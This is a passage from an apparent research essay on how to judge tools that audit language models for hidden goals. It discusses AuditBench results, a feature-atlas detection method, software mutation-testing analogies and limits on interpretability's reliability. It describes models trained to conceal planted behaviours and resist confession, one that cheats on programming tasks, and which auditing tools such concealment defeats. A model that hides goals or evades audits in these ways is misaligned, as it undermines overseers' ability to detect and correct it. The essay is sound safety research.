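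The researchers taught each behaviour either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools, averaged over all the models.

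| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a piece of plain text outside the chat format. In the assisted versions, another language model writes a varied set of prompts for the tool and runs them all. The agent needed this help, because when it had to operate text completion by itself, it did not use the tool in two-thirds of the audits. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often reported problems they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

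Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had been trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% when it had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On these hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with chat alone, and the best tool improved on chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

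Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, whichever training against confession they had received. Those models had learned to write documents about their own behaviour, which is what text completion prompts them to do. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations and largely disappeared when those models had received the stronger training against confession. Testing only the document-trained models would therefore have made the tool look excellent. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks with only one training configuration "risk building false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets".

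Tools that examine a model's internals show a similar pattern. On models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models were document-trained, but made almost no difference if they were conversation-trained. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

The researchers had developed their tools on 12 models, none of which had the stronger training, so the strongly trained models are the closest thing in AuditBench to a held-out training recipe. The tools may have been too closely adapted to the development models, or the stronger training may have made the behaviours harder to find. Developing a second set of tools on the strongly trained models would help distinguish these explanations.

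Some individual results are still impressive. Using chat alone, the agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 audits. It found it eight times with sparse autoencoders, 14 times with activation oracles, and 15 times each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion. For the model that cheats on programming problems, however, sparse autoencoders turned up relevant evidence, in the form of features about the format of such problems, but the agent still failed to guess that the model was cheating.

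AuditBench covers a good range of difficulty levels and planting methods, but it has no clean models, so every audit has something to find. The agent also gets ten guesses, so it could be right by luck. An agent that knew the 14 behaviours could name any ten of them and be right 71% of the time. The agent in the study did not have the list, but a future agent might if its training data included the published benchmark. A simple control would be to have the agent audit ordinary Llama and count how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours by chance.

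Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every model showed its behaviour more than ordinary Llama did, but they did not equalise the rates across models. Some of the difference between the training methods could therefore come from how strongly the models showed their behaviours.

### A claim from July 2026

Applied to a single paper, these criteria can change the meaning of a perfect score. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a way to find what is unusual about a new model. They first learn a dictionary of features shared by four other models, which they call an atlas. They then use those features to reconstruct as much as possible of the new model's activations and examine what is left:

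*r* = *h* − *D z*

Here *h* is the new model's activations, *z* is the activity of the shared features, and *D* is a set of weights that maps *z* into the new model's activation space. The remainder, *r*, should contain whatever the new model doesn't share with the other four. A second dictionary splits *r* into features that an auditor can inspect.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in Mistral 7B and in a Qwen model of about the same size: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For both models, the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary was consistently about the planted objective. On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth in a dictionary shared between Mistral and one other model.

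One clear advantage of the method is that it does not need the model from before the backdoor was planted, and that its atlas was built without any version of the model under test. An outside auditor could work under the same conditions.

But the researchers already knew what the planted objective was. They ranked features by how much more active each was on conversations that showed the objective than on ordinary ones. This required knowing which prompts would bring the objective out, and finding such prompts is a large part of a real audit.

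The test was also easy. The models pursued the planted objective in response to every prompt meant to elicit it and never in response to the control prompts. The phrase "Consider Lunaria Mousse" was among the texts that most activated one of the recovered features. Counting which words were more common in the first set of conversations would probably have turned up "Lunaria" too. Without this baseline, it's hard to know how much the atlas contributed.

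The comparison with other tools has a similar problem. The second dictionary learned from a few hundred conversations chosen for the test, while the rival dictionaries were trained on 400 million tokens. The conversations for one objective contained only about 17,000 usable token positions, so the rival dictionaries must have been trained almost entirely on other text. Wu and Che could isolate the benefit of the atlas by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same conversations.

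They also suppressed the features they had found, which reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. This suggests the features are connected to the behaviour, but Wu and Che note that such interventions can make answers generic, and a generic answer would also count as a success. The control prompts don't rule this out, because the planted behaviour was already absent on them.

In unmodified Qwen, the same method picked out features linked to a law-and-order framing of political topics. Suppressing them reduced the share of answers with this framing from 100% to 42%. The finding is interesting because nobody had planted the framing, but without a list of Qwen's real peculiarities, we can't tell how many the method missed.

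Wu and Che call their main test "a synthetic-injection benchmark". It supports the claim that their method can isolate a conspicuous planted objective without the original model, once an auditor has prompts that reveal the objective. It gives little reason to expect the method to discover an objective the auditor does not yet suspect. The ranking test included no clean models, and Wu and Che planted objectives in only one way, so a sensible next step would be a blind version with clean models and a second planting technique.

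### What software testers learned from planted faults

Software testers also use planted faults to judge their methods, and they have spent decades comparing the results with those on real faults.

The oldest use is fault seeding. Suppose a team plants 100 faults in a program, and its tests find 80 of them along with 40 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the tests also found 80% of the real faults, so the program had about 50 and about ten remain. But if the tests found only 40% of the real faults, the program had 100 and 60 remain. This estimate therefore depends on planted and real faults being equally easy to find, which is a stronger assumption than the difficulty ordering.

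Testers now usually plant faults automatically, by making thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a plus sign replaced by a minus sign. These copies are called mutants, and a test set's mutation score is the percentage of mutants it can distinguish from the original program.

Real faults are often more complicated than a changed sign. Testers justify using mutants with the coupling hypothesis, which holds that tests able to detect all the simple faults in a program will usually detect the complex ones too. Success on planted backdoors lacks this kind of premise. The coupling hypothesis doesn't require each planted fault to be as hard to find as a real one, because the evidence comes from detecting a range of simple faults.

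*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined this premise using 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, the researchers compared a set of tests that missed it with the same set plus one test that caught it, to check whether tests that exposed real faults also exposed mutants.

The study found a coupling effect for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger ways of making mutants, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. These results show that planted faults can resemble many real ones, and they identify kinds of fault for which the resemblance fails. They don't mean that tests which catch every mutant will catch 73% of real faults.

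Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that larger test sets tend to catch both more mutants and more real faults. They studied C programs as well as Java ones, and when they compared test sets of the same size, the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest added a lot of noise to the score.

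Mutants were still useful, because sets of tests with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than randomly chosen sets of the same size. A mutation score may therefore be a poor way to compare two ordinary sets of tests but still a good target for someone trying to improve one.

In software testing, Andrews (2005) found that mutants, which are automatically generated faults, were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. People asked to plant a fault may choose a subtle one. If something similar happens with hidden behaviours in AI models, a method's failure to find a carefully planted example is weaker evidence against the method than it looks.

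Such conclusions can be fragile. Papadakis and colleagues report that a later study, using the same C program and the same 38 faults as some of Andrews's work, found only a weak relationship between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. AI researchers with only a few real cases should probably expect similar disagreements.

### Calibrating detectors on real cases

To repeat the software studies, AI researchers would first need a collection of confirmed real cases. Software testers have *Defects4J*, a database of real, reproducible faults. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) built it because real faults were hard to extract and reproduce, so researchers often used planted ones instead.

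The 2014 comparison with mutants shows how much work this takes. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 program changes that developers had described as fixing a fault. They could compile both versions for 836 of these, reproduce the fault in 437, and separate the repair from unrelated changes in 357, or 30% of the original set.

Language model developers could begin a similar archive with problems they have already found and corrected. The early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian would be a good candidate, since Anthropic traced the behaviour to faulty training examples. For each case, the archive would need the model before and after the correction, and evidence of the cause. Separating the correction from other changes would be harder than in software, because retraining can also affect unrelated behaviour.

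Researchers could then plant similar behaviours in other models, make them occur at the same rates as the real ones, and run many detectors on both the planted and the real cases. If the detectors that did best on planted cases also did best on real ones, planted tests would be useful for choosing between methods. To estimate the detection rate on real cases from a planted score, researchers would also need to know how much detection usually drops from planted to real cases, and whether the drop is similar across methods and kinds of behaviour.

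Studies comparing the detection of planted and real behaviours would have to control for effort, just as software-testing studies must control for the number of tests. An auditor with a stronger AI agent and more time may find more of both kinds of behaviour, even if the tool being tested adds nothing. The blind auditing game could not separate these influences because its teams differed in size, experience, hours and access.

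Such an archive would contain only problems that somebody had found, just as the software database contains only faults that developers had fixed. A method calibrated on these cases might still miss goals that had escaped every earlier audit. For strategic deception, researchers would also face the labeling problem that Smith and colleagues describe, because no test can confirm an intention to deceive as simply as a failing test can confirm a software fault.

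Outside researchers would also need access to the models, and companies may not want to share faulty versions of their products. A company could instead run other people's detectors on its own archive and publish the results. The detectors' designers should not know in advance which problems the archive contains.

### What moderate reliability is good for

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has co-written work on the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors, argued in 2025 that no current approach is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He gave a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. If that required a detector to miss no more than one hidden goal in a thousand, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 independent planted models without a miss to support the claim at 95% confidence, and the result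 would apply only to planted goals. At the same confidence level, a perfect score on all 56 AuditBench models could not rule out a miss rate of about 5%, even if those models were independent.

Nanda came to think that interpretability should be held to the same high standard as behavioural tests because its problems are equally serious. He had once accepted the common argument that a deceptive AI can write whatever its developers want to read but would find it much harder to fake its internal workings. Existing interpretability tools leave errors in their reconstructions of a model's activations, and networks can represent many concepts in overlapping ways that are hard to separate. An auditor who finds no sign of deception also needs to know how much of the model the tools missed.

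One reader replied that somebody who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they are meant to explain. Nanda worried that the auditor might still have misinterpreted things in the understood part. He did not claim that high reliability is impossible, and he allowed that a breakthrough, perhaps by future AI researchers, could make it more achievable.

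He advised combining interpretability with other imperfect methods: reading a model's written reasoning, questioning several copies that can't coordinate their answers, and setting up situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. A reader pointed out another advantage of combining methods. Companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, so questioning may work less well on a product than on a model organism, and internal signals might then be more trustworthy than answers.

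Suppose a developer's model has a 5% chance of having a hidden goal, and two methods each detect 60% of hidden goals and wrongly flag 5% of clean models. A clean result from one method lowers the chance of a hidden goal to 2.2%. A clean result from both lowers it to 0.9% if their errors are independent, but the second method adds almost nothing if it misses the same goals as the first. Testers can measure this overlap on models with planted goals, though it may differ for emergent goals.

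A detector with 60% sensitivity would be a poor basis for declaring a superintelligent system safe. It could still help a developer choose which models to examine more closely, and it would have a considerable chance of catching a model that was hiding something. Nanda thinks such methods could be most valuable for powerful pre-superintelligent systems, which may be dangerous but should be easier to evaluate and control.
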